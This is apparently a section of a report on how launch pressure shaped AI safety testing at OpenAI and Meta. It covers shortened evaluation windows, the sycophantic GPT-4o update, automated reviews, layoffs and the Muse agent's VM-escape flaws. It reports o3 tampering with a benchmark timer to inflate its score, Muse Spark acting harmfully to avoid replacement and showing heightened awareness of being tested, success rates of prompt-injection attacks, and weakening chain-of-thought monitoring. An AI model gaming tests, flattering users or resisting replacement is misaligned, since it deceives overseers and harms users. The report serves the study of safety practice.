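The testing window shrank from about seven months to ten weeks, and then perhaps to a few weeks, when measured from outsiders' first access. There is no clear decline when measured from the final version, since GPT-4's final version may have been tested for only a few days. The reduction is probably real, because OpenAI did not deny it when Criddle asked and attributed it to more efficient testing. But comparing six months with one week exaggerates it, because the six months include work on early versions and the one week leaves most of that work out.

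### The week before GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, and the company's leaders had set a May launch date. Some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet that date, according to the three people who spoke to the Washington Post. Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and added, "We basically failed at the process."

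The party shows that the leaders expected to launch on time, but not that they would have ignored a bad result. Employees also expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI seemed to treat its much-praised new procedure as an afterthought.

The testing team's representative described more preparation than the story of the party suggests. The representative saw in April that time would be short and agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held practice runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

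The launch date was fixed, so it was sensible to have a fallback plan that let managers reject the new version without cancelling the launch. But the plan could work only if any danger appeared within the week and the advisers recognized it in the time left.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The representative said a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team had told itself not to do it again. Both sides therefore agree that the tests were done in a week and under pressure, but disagree about whether they were good enough. None of the three critics named a danger that the tests had missed.

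Two former employees gave related accounts under their own names. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a team working on the long-term risks of AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. Saunders left in February, before the GPT-4o tests that spring, so his account is evidence only about earlier launches.

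The one-week figure also excludes much of the review. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red teamers tested successive versions from early March to late June. Ten had the earliest version, 30 had one with some safeguards, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases. Much of their work concerned speech, the newest part of the model. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI built a filter to cut off such conversations. Held said that OpenAI had delayed some multimedia features past the May launch to continue safety work. Speech, the riskiest new feature, therefore got more time than the text model.

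People used GPT-4o for almost three months before they could read its test results. OpenAI released the system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. METR, the outside evaluator, published its own report on the model on 7 August, according to its *Evaluation reports*.

Held also promised more time for testing in future. Criddle's report appeared nine months later.

### How long outsiders had with o3

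Criddle's sources blamed the shorter tests on competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI had not declared an emergency at the time, as it later did in December 2025, so if the sources were right, ordinary commercial pressure was enough to shorten testing.

At least one tester, METR, had more than a week. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) puts METR's work on o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, at 15 days, while The Decoder described it as a three-week evaluation. Both could be right if METR had access for longer than it spent on the tests. METR still wrote that it had done the work "in a relatively short time", as quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It had tried the models only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that more effort would have produced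 higher scores.

A low score can mean either that a model lacks an ability or that the testers haven't yet found how to elicit it. OpenAI likewise described its own test results as a lower bound on what the models could do. Less testing time tends to lower that bound, which makes a model look safer than it is.

Publication, at least, had improved since GPT-4o. METR's report on o3 came out on 16 April 2025, the day of the release.

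### What a seven-day window would have missed

A person who had tested GPT-4 told Criddle that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. If the review had lasted seven days and otherwise gone the same way, those discoveries would have come about seven weeks after the release. How much this matters depends heavily on why the capabilities took so long to find, but the tester did not explain that or say which capabilities they were.

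The testers may simply have needed many hours of trying things. Suppose each dangerous ability has the same small chance of turning up on any given day, and takes 60 days to find on average. The chance of finding a particular one within *t* days is then

1 − e^(−*t*/60)

This comes to 11% for seven days and 95% for 180 days. If a model had ten such abilities, testers could expect to find one of them in a week and nine or ten in six months. To find as many in a week, they would have to work about 26 times as many hours a day. Scaling up from the 50 experts who tested GPT-4 would take nearly 1,300 people, or a great deal of automation.

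Alternatively, the right specialist may have joined late. OpenAI began looking for outside experts only after training ended, so recruitment probably took up some of the first two months. A company with specialists already waiting, as OpenAI had for GPT-4o, might find the same ability on the first day. If the specialist did join late, the six months included a lot of waiting, and shortening them would do little harm.

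The discovery may also have depended on earlier ones. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes testing in rounds, in which OpenAI guessed which areas were riskiest, tested them, and revised its guess. If each round takes two weeks, a problem that appears only in the fourth round will take about two months to find, no matter how many people are testing.

All three explanations probably played some part. One anonymous recollection isn't enough to show how much a week of testing would have missed, but it makes it hard to believe that a week would have been nearly as good as the six months GPT-4 originally got.

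A short testing period also leaves little time to fix what the tests find. If testers find a fault two months into a six-month review, developers have four months to fix it and test again. If they find it on day six of a seven-day review, the lab can realistically only delay the release, fall back on an older version or accept the risk.

### Which tests automation can speed up

OpenAI told Criddle that it had shortened its evaluations by making them more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

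Some tests can be finished much faster by running them on many machines at once. OpenAI gave o3 more than 100 hacking challenges and 16 attempts at each, for a total of over 1,600 attempts. If each attempt took an hour, running them one after another would take about 67 days, while 100 machines working in parallel would finish in about 16 hours. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests can also be run in parallel, as can a set of 350 multiple-choice questions about virology.

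Automation can also spare a lab from repeating human work. For one biology test, OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer the questions, and it can compare later models with their scores. Another model graded long answers about biological threats, after OpenAI had checked its grades against those of a biosecurity expert. A test that takes months to develop for one model may take only hours to run on the next, so a shorter testing period doesn't always mean a weaker review.

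But good tests become too easy as models improve. OpenAI noted that its long-form questions on biological threats were close to saturation, the point at which models score too well for the results to distinguish between them. People then have to write harder questions, most urgently when models are improving quickly.

Automated tests are also worst at finding problems that nobody has thought of. METR asked o3 to make a program run faster, and in 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time. Software that recorded only the final score would have counted some of these runs as excellent, so METR had to find out how the model got its results.

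Automation has since taken over some of this work. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning. This caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results might be misleading, and expected to need considerable further work as models improved. Reviewing written reasoning depends on models writing down their real reasoning. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was warning that this monitoring was becoming less effective. The article also describes AI agents speeding up OpenAI's research. Such agents might also help write new safety tests, though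 people would still have to judge the tests' quality.

Some of the slowest tests require fine-tuning, in which a lab trains a model further on specialized material, such as virology data, to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. OpenAI had committed to testing customized models this way, but Criddle reported that it had done so only to a limited extent, using an older and less capable model. People familiar with such tests said they were expensive because they needed new data, outside experts, engineers and computing power. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that skipping them could lead labs to underestimate their models' worst risks. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* noted that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result only for GPT-4o.

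OpenAI answered that there was no agreed way to run such tests and that it was confident in its own methods. It did test versions of o3 that it had trained to answer harmful requests instead of refusing them. This training doesn't necessarily teach the model any more virology, so the tests only partly address Adler's criticism. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, a later model that anyone could download and retrain. It tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and changed its method after outside reviewers commented on it.

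### When the next model is only a small step

Short tests are also easier to defend if a new model differs little from one the lab has already tested. GPT-4o fits this description fairly well, apart from its voice. It performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, and OpenAI found no risks from text and images beyond those it had described for GPT-4.

The argument is much weaker for o3. METR found that o3 was better at working alone than earlier trends had led it to expect. Several of OpenAI's biology tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, a capability that would have put them in the "High" category. A small measurement error matters more when a model is close to a threshold, and METR had just said that more work would probably have raised the scores.

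OpenAI judged o3 under a version of the Preparedness Framework that it had published the day before. According to Fortune, the earlier version had ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Safety experts were divided over the changes. The Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 was below "High" in all three risk categories, so OpenAI did not need the new provision that let it consider rivals' releases.

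### Testing one version and releasing another

Criddle's sources also complained that OpenAI ran some safety tests on checkpoints that engineers later improved. OpenAI's safety reports referred to "near-final" versions. A former member of the technical staff called it "bad practice" to release a model different from the one evaluated. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched.

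The system card for o3 supports parts of both accounts. METR tested earlier checkpoints, and red teamers looking for problems with images received several near-final ones. OpenAI combined the results from these checkpoints, so readers can't tell whether the later ones behaved differently. But OpenAI also ran a last set of automated tests on the final launch candidates and gave those candidates to outside assessors.

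If a lab tested only the final version, it would have no time for slow tests unless it postponed the release. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic compromised by running slow tests on an earlier snapshot and quick, automatic tests on the final version. This works better if the lab runs the quick tests on both versions, because if the scores are similar, the slow tests' results probably still hold. This check fails if late changes affect something that none of the quick tests measure, as changes to GPT-4o did nine days after the release of o3.

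### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it soon had to withdraw. Small updates like this are supposed to need little testing. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch. This time, among other changes, it trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

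OpenAI's in-house experts usually spend a lot of time talking to a new version before launch to see whether anything feels wrong. Some had a vague sense that this version was off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model. But none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

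OpenAI gave more weight to good scores on the standard tests and a successful A/B test than to what it called the experts' "subjective flags". In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users.

The A/B test results were a less independent check on the model's training than they seemed. People often like being agreed with, so training on their ratings can make a model more flattering, and an A/B test that counts ratings will then show the flattery as an improvement. A longer or larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The experts were valuable because they judged the model by a different standard. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

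OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure could affect many of them.

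OpenAI said it had the warning before the launch and gave it too little weight, so a longer testing window might not have changed the decision. It did not cite a lack of time in either of its explanations. OpenAI was describing its own mistake, but its account is detailed and unflattering. The software developer Simon Willison called the first explanation "relatively thin". In Willison (2025), *2nd May 2025*, he welcomed the second and compared it to a good engineering report on a service failure.

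OpenAI then changed its release process. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some users, and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Most importantly, it said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. An expert's concerns could therefore block a launch, but OpenAI didn't say how many experts would have to share them or who would decide.

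## Meta's crowded AI division and its DeepSeek war rooms, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI shortened its tests of GPT-4o and o3 without declaring an emergency. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and makes the Llama models, came closer to declaring one in January 2025, when a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed its AI division. Some of the division's staff also thought it had hired far too many people.

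Crowding and panic probably both made Meta's models worse, but it is much harder to show that they weakened safety review. Meta automated many reviews and laid off reviewers, though largely in another part of the company and for other reasons.

### The four war rooms

DeepSeek, a startup backed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its R1 model in January 2025 and said it performed as well as models such as ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost. Someone claiming to work at Meta then posted on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that the company's generative AI group was in a panic. A blogger writing as sseen reproduced the text in *Meta genai org in panic mode*.

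According to the post, the trouble began when an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, beat the still-unreleased Llama 4 on benchmarks. Engineers were "moving frantically" to take DeepSeek's work apart and copy what they could. Managers worried about justifying the group's cost, because it had dozens of "leaders" who each earned more than the roughly $5.5 million DeepSeek had reportedly spent on training V3. The poster thought the group should have stayed small and focused on engineering, but people who wanted a share of the credit for AI had joined and inflated its hiring.

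A single anonymous post is usually weak evidence, but The Information, a technology news site, soon reported that Meta had set up four war rooms to respond to DeepSeek. According to the summary in *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), two teams studied how High-Flyer had made the models so cheap to train and run, so that Meta could use the same tactics for Llama. A third tried to find out what data DeepSeek had used, and the fourth considered how to restructure Llama based on DeepSeek's models.

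None of the four war rooms had a safety task in this account, which came from one anonymous employee. Meta's safety staff may have carried on with their usual work. Where the war rooms' engineers came from would matter more. If managers took them from testing, this was firefighting, but if they came from other product work, safety review may have lost nothing. Any squeeze on safety work would have come from a shortage of attention or experienced people rather than money, since Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had just announced AI spending of up to $65 billion for the coming year.

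Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill played the episode down, telling The Information that the company regularly evaluated competing models, as The Decoder reported. His statement is consistent with the war rooms having existed. Meta's director of AI infrastructure, Mathew Oldham, had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model might outperform the next version of Llama, which suggests more than a routine comparison. The evidence that the war rooms existed is therefore fairly strong, but "panic" is one employee's description of the mood.

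### Llama 4 and an unhappy division

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a little over two months after the reports of the war rooms. That is very little time to redesign a large model, so any restructuring of Llama 4 in response to DeepSeek was probably rushed. But the war-room report describes only what the teams had to study, not how much of Llama 4 they changed.

The Llama family received a "middling reaction" from users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the questions used to test it, which can raise a model's scores by letting it memorize the answers. A Meta AI executive who has since left wrote on X that the accusation was "simply not true", according to Fortune (2026).

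The accusation concerned tests of Llama 4's abilities, and nobody in these accounts alleged that Meta had manipulated a safety test. The same practice would be more dangerous in safety testing, because a model that had memorized the right refusals could pass and still help with a harmful request worded slightly differently.

In July 2025, Tijmen Blankevoort, a departing research scientist, criticized the division in a 2,000-word essay on Meta's internal message board. He wrote that he had "yet to meet someone" in the generative AI group who truly enjoyed being there, and that most people did not know what its mission was, according to Investing.com's *Meta researcher criticizes company’s AI culture in scathing essay* (2025). He also described a "culture of fear" and blamed constant performance reviews and repeated layoffs, according to NDTV's *Metastatic Cancer* (2025).

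Investing.com put the division at nearly 2,000 people and NDTV at over 2,000, but both drew on The Information's reporting, so these are probably two roundings of one figure. Organizational bloat requires duplicated work or unclear ownership as well as a large headcount. Blankevoort's complaint about the mission and other employees' complaints of infighting and a lack of focus are some evidence of those problems.

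Neither account of the essay mentions safety testing. A culture of fear could still affect it, because an employee who expects more layoffs has a strong reason not to delay a launch.

### How security work on Llama began

Joshua Saxe worked on AI security at Meta from summer 2022 to February 2026. In *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)* (Saxe, 2026), he recalls reading the Llama team's posts on the internal message board and then writing to its members about how to start security work on the model. He and his team got AI protections into Meta's smart glasses and WhatsApp in the same way.

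This openness let a security specialist with a good idea start working on one of the company's most important AI systems within a week, without waiting for a reorganization. But it also made some protections depend on someone like Saxe noticing they were missing. If a lab assigns an owner to each part of a safety review in advance, a new product gets the review even when nobody finds it interesting.

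Saxe also explains how ownership became unclear. When Zuckerberg announced a new priority, people rushed to join the teams created for it, whether or not they believed in it, and competed for the most glamorous responsibilities. Saxe saw this first in virtual reality and then in AI, where many of the product leaders who joined had little experience with current models. He thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had a stronger shared purpose, though not necessarily smarter people.

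Handing over work could put a person's job at risk. Saxe had started a project that applied language models to content moderation, and it grew into an organization. When several colleagues of the same rank joined, he passed his responsibilities to them and soon had nothing clear to do. His manager began to signal that he would lose his job unless he found a role. A tester who has seen this happen may keep work they should hand over, or start a new project when an old one needs maintenance.

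Meta's performance system added to the problem. Data scientists measured nearly everything employees did, and staff worked to improve their numbers even when these did not reflect the actual problem. Prevented accidents are especially hard to count. Still, Saxe credits Meta's rewards and punishments with producing "some great AI security work". He left soon after a promotion, and his account is more credible because he was criticizing a system that had treated him well. He describes how security work started and who wanted to own it, but not any power to stop a Llama release.

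### Automating the product reviews

Meta also has a much older kind of safety review, which checks new app features for risks to privacy, children and public debate. Until 2025, human reviewers did almost all of this work, and a feature could not reach billions of users without their approval. Internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* set out a plan to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. Meta was already carrying out the plan in April and May 2025.

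Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements. A person reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it involves a new kind of risk or the team chooses to ask for more feedback.

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would keep using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also audits the automated decisions. However, NPR found that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people, although this doesn't establish that Meta went ahead. The documents also indicated that decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

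The plan could have improved the reviews that people still did. Suppose 100 reviewers check 1,000 changes a month, so each change gets a tenth of a reviewer's month. If software takes over 900 of the changes and the company keeps 50 reviewers, each remaining change gets half a reviewer's month, five times as much as before. If the company keeps only ten reviewers, each remaining change gets the same amount of time as before, even though these are the hardest changes to review.

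The gain also depends on sending the right changes to human reviewers. In a hypothetical case where the software wrongly passes 2% of the 900 changes it handles each month, 18 risky ones would get through, and an audit that rechecks one in twenty would catch about one of them. Meta's assurance about low-risk decisions therefore depends on how well it can recognize a low risk in advance.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, doubted that product teams could do this well. Most of their members are not privacy experts, and Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought AI could reduce duplicated effort and was necessary for reviews that were both fast and good, provided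 people kept a check on it.

The plan probably had little to do with DeepSeek. NPR traced it to a years-long effort to speed Meta up amid competition from TikTok, Snap and OpenAI. It also came shortly after Meta ended its fact-checking programme and loosened its hate speech rules, which suggests a broader change in its leaders' priorities.

### Two sets of cuts in one week

In June 2025, Meta put its AI work into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. Zuckerberg appointed him to jolt the work into "wartime mode", according to Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026). In October, Wang cut about 600 jobs. He wrote to staff that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", as quoted in Nusca (2025), *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more*.

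The division had around 3,000 employees afterwards, according to CNBC figures cited in Shibu (2025), *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. It would have had about 3,600 before. The new organization included other teams besides the generative AI group, so this does not mean that the group had nearly doubled since July.

Some arithmetic supports Wang's reasoning. Cutting the staff from 3,600 to 3,000 removes a sixth of the people but 31% of the pairs who might need to talk to each other. But his memo also said each person would become "more load-bearing", which has a drawback. If only one person understands how to run a difficult test, the test may stop when that person leaves.

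The cuts affected Meta's long-standing research lab, FAIR, and teams working on AI products and infrastructure. Wang spared TBD Lab, which builds the large language models and kept hiring. This suggests that he was concentrating responsibility for the models in one group more than shrinking Meta's AI effort. It is unclear how many of the 600 had worked on safety.

In the same week, Meta cut jobs in its risk organization, with a direct effect on review. Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff that Meta had moved from manual to more automated reviews and needed fewer people in some areas. The cuts affected the managers of the product risk programme, a shared services group, and a group for global security and privacy.

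Protti said automation had made compliance more accurate and reliable and let people concentrate on complex, high-impact decisions. Meta spokesperson Thomas Richards said the changes reflected the programme's maturity. Meta did not say how many reviewers it had cut, so outsiders cannot tell whether hard cases got more or less human attention.

### Safety reports for the Muse models

Meta's testing of its most advanced models became easier to examine in 2026. On 8 April, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the new organization it had spent billions of dollars to staff and equip (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). The same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a stricter safety framework and promised reports on how well the company's models met it.

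| Model | Release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Full report dated 28 April |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | Full report dated the same day |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Model card at launch, with a full report to follow "soon" |

People used Muse Spark for 20 days before they could read its full results, unless the April report is a revision of an earlier version. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder's model card covered the most serious risks, including biological misuse and loss of human control. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* promised that the additional evaluations would come later.

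Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is over 150 pages long and includes results that reflect poorly on the model. Before adding safeguards, Meta judged that Muse Spark met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats. Its framework allowed a release only if safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and Meta concluded that they had. Apollo Research, an external evaluator, found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model it had examined before. Meta then found signs that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them tests of dangerous capabilities.

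The report also names the people who made the key decisions about risk. They were the Chief AI Officer, Wang, and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who consulted Meta's legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. Responsibility was much clearer than in Saxe's account of the Llama years. But Wang was also responsible for helping Meta catch up with its rivals, so one of the two main judges of a model's safety had a strong interest in releasing it. The governance section of the July report on Muse Spark 1.1 refers to the framework's decision-making process without naming anyone.

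Some of the weaknesses Meta reported in April had nearly disappeared by July. One test gives a model acting as an agent the chance to do harm to pursue its goals or avoid replacement. Muse Spark behaved harmfully 47.7% of the time, compared with 0% for rival models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The rate for Muse Spark 1.1 was 1.1%, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Another test checks whether instructions hidden in documents or web pages can hijack the model, and the success rate of these attacks fell from 11.9% to 0.7%.

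In April, Meta argued that many of the agent tests did not yet apply because its chatbot could not take such actions for users. The tests did apply by July, when Meta was offering the model to outside developers who could give it tools. Meta seems to have measured the problem early and fixed it before it mattered, as a safety review should. However, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 55.1 on a test of how well a model understands its own situation, up from 29.3. A model that is better at recognizing tests may behave better in them than it does elsewhere.

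Meta also relied on outside testers, including Apollo and the security company Irregular. Irregular tested Muse Spark's hacking ability, as described in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Its collaboration with Meta had just begun.

### The layoffs of May 2026

On 20 May 2026, Meta laid off around 8,000 people, about 10% of its workforce. It moved another 7,000 to AI projects, according to a source quoted in NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). Together, the layoffs and transfers affected nearly one employee in five. A Meta spokesperson declined to say which teams were growing or shrinking, so there is no public count of safety staff before and after the changes.

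Zuckerberg had considered much deeper cuts. A plan drawn up in January would have shrunk many teams by 60% and had AI do much of their work, according to a Reuters investigation that Gergely recounts in *The Pulse*. The night before the first round of layoffs, Meta stopped planning a second. Even so, some teams lost 30–40% of their people and struggled to cope. Infrastructure and product teams also lost 20–30% of their engineers to data labelling, in which people prepare or mark examples for training AI. Some of those engineers took critical knowledge of their old systems with them.

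Gergely links this period to a series of failures. In the worst, anyone could take over an Instagram account, including Barack Obama's, by asking an AI bot to replace the owner's email address. This doesn't prove that the layoffs removed someone who would have caught the flaw, since it may have existed before them.

Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era* reports that the reorganization also left some managers with about 50 direct reports, and that Meta later proposed a cap of about 20. Meeting each person for half an hour a week would take a manager 25 hours with 50 reports and 10 hours with 20. With fewer layers of management, a warning passes through fewer people, but the manager who receives it may have no time to listen.

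The people who test the Muse models evidently kept working. Meta credited its April and July reports to teams with the same names, one for preparedness, red teaming and alignment and the other for AI security. The July report came out 50 days after the layoffs. The teams may have shrunk in between, but they still had a long report ready on the day of a release.

### The rush before the Muse agent

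The clearest case of launch pressure at Meta came in September 2026 and involved Muse, a personal agent built on these models. Muse can read a user's email, messages and calendar and act on the user's behalf. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that is supposed to isolate it from other users and from Meta's internal systems.

Shortly before Muse launched, engineers found several ways for an agent to escape its virtual machine. At least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive Meta databases, according to internal documents and an anonymous employee cited in Koebler (2026), *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*. The problem reached Zuckerberg, and several security teams worked nights and weekends to fix it. They started on 27 August, 12 days before Meta launched Muse on 8 September.

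The employee said managers wanted fixes that would not delay the launch, and that this led to "half-baked protections". In an internal post, three Meta executives confirmed the rush and its starting date, but not that the protections were half-baked. They wrote that the work had lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it may have continued after the launch. Meta told Koebler that it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private. On launch day it had also published *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a long explanation of the agent's design.

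Parts of this episode count in Meta's favour. The engineers found the flaws before any customer could exploit them, and their warning reached the chief executive, which threat rigidity would make less likely. Koebler notes that a late security push is not unusual before a big launch. But the fixed date is worrying, because it left 12 days to repair flaws that could have exposed the company's own databases.

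More problems appeared after the launch. An outside researcher found a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, and Meta strengthened its safety warning, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts in which staff reported that the agent had read encrypted personal messages, invented information about purchases and sent people chats apparently meant for others. Meta called these incidents isolated, according to Constantin's *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (2026). Because the posts came from staff who had noticed a problem, they can't be used to estimate how common such problems were.

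### What crowding and panic can explain

If the anonymous poster was right, Llama 4 had fallen behind DeepSeek V3 before Meta set up the war rooms, so panic cannot explain the original lag, although it may have made the finished model worse. Crowding is a better explanation because it came earlier, and Blankevoort, Saxe and the poster all described a lack of focus in Meta's AI work. But DeepSeek had also found cheaper methods, which would have embarrassed even a well-run division.

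Meta's recovery is consistent with the crowding explanation. After Wang concentrated the work in a smaller group, Meta produced what Ars Technica called its most credible model yet. But the company had also spent billions of dollars on new researchers and equipment, so the smaller group doesn't fully explain the recovery.

The accounts from 2025 don't show that the DeepSeek panic harmed safety review. They include no evidence that Meta dropped a planned test of Llama 4, moved a tester into a war room or brought the release forward over someone's objection. Automating product reviews did reduce human checking, but Meta's leaders chose to do it to launch faster, and they probably would have done so even if DeepSeek had never released a model.

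Shrinking the organization clarified who was responsible for testing Meta's models, and that work gained named decision-makers and a published standard. It also left fewer staff to review products, and product teams gained the power to decide whether a person should look at their work.

The Muse agent needed both kinds of review. A model can do well in tests of biological knowledge and still run on a badly isolated virtual machine or connect to messages its user never meant to share. These are largely product faults, and Meta had been cutting reviewers who worked on product risks. Meta's executives called Muse "a fundamentally different paradigm", so under company policy it should have gone to human experts as a novel and complex case. Whether the cuts contributed to the agent's problems depends on how many of those experts examined it, how long they had, and whether any of them could have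 delayed the launch.

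## OpenAI's code red and repeated reorganizations, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI declared an emergency in December 2025, eleven months after DeepSeek alarmed Meta, and then reorganized about five times in the first eight months of 2026. The emergency shortened the time available to test GPT-5.2, the model OpenAI released during it, by less than three weeks, if at all. The reorganizations are more worrying, because they changed who was responsible for safety tests while several experienced safety leaders were leaving.

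### What Altman ordered

Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025 and added it to its search engine and other products the same day. The model did well on tests of mathematics and coding. ChatGPT still had far more users, about 800 million a week, but OpenAI was spending cash quickly and counting on raising another $100 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned staff in a memo to expect "rough vibes".

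Altman declared the code red in another memo on 1 December. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he called it "a critical time for ChatGPT" and said OpenAI would put more resources into improving the product and delay other projects, including advertising. He also promised to release a new reasoning model the following week, which he said had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. The Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI would delay its shopping and health agents and a personal assistant called Pulse. The people responsible for improving ChatGPT would hold a daily call, and Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams.

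This was a code red in the strict sense. None of the reported orders concerned safety testing, but they could have helped or hindered it. Agents that spend a user's money or give health advice need long reviews, so delaying two of them may have freed some reviewers. But the temporary transfers could have taken engineers away from safety work. The daily call could also have narrowed the information being considered, as research on threat rigidity predicts, but only if nobody from safety was on it.

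OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, presented the code red as an ordinary way to focus a company. "For a company that's doing a bazillion things, it's actually quite refreshing," he said, as quoted in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*. He acknowledged that the step mattered more because OpenAI's headcount and number of projects had grown so much. On this view, the code red was a crude fix for a problem that growth had partly caused.

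Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, when ChatGPT appeared. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said that Google had held back its chatbot because the product "still had a lot of issues", but would probably have launched one within a few months anyway. Google went on to release an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures and a search feature whose answers recommended eating glue. Goldman describes these failures but does not show that haste caused them. They do suggest that a company that releases an unfinished product to compete may still be fixing it in public a year or more later.

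### Whether competition moved GPT-5.2 forward

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. The Verge had reported the week before that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December but moved it up because of competition.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said the company had worked on the model for many months (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Other executives said business customers, including the legal startup Harvey and the note-taking company Notion, had been trying the model for "several weeks". If so, a working version existed before the code red.

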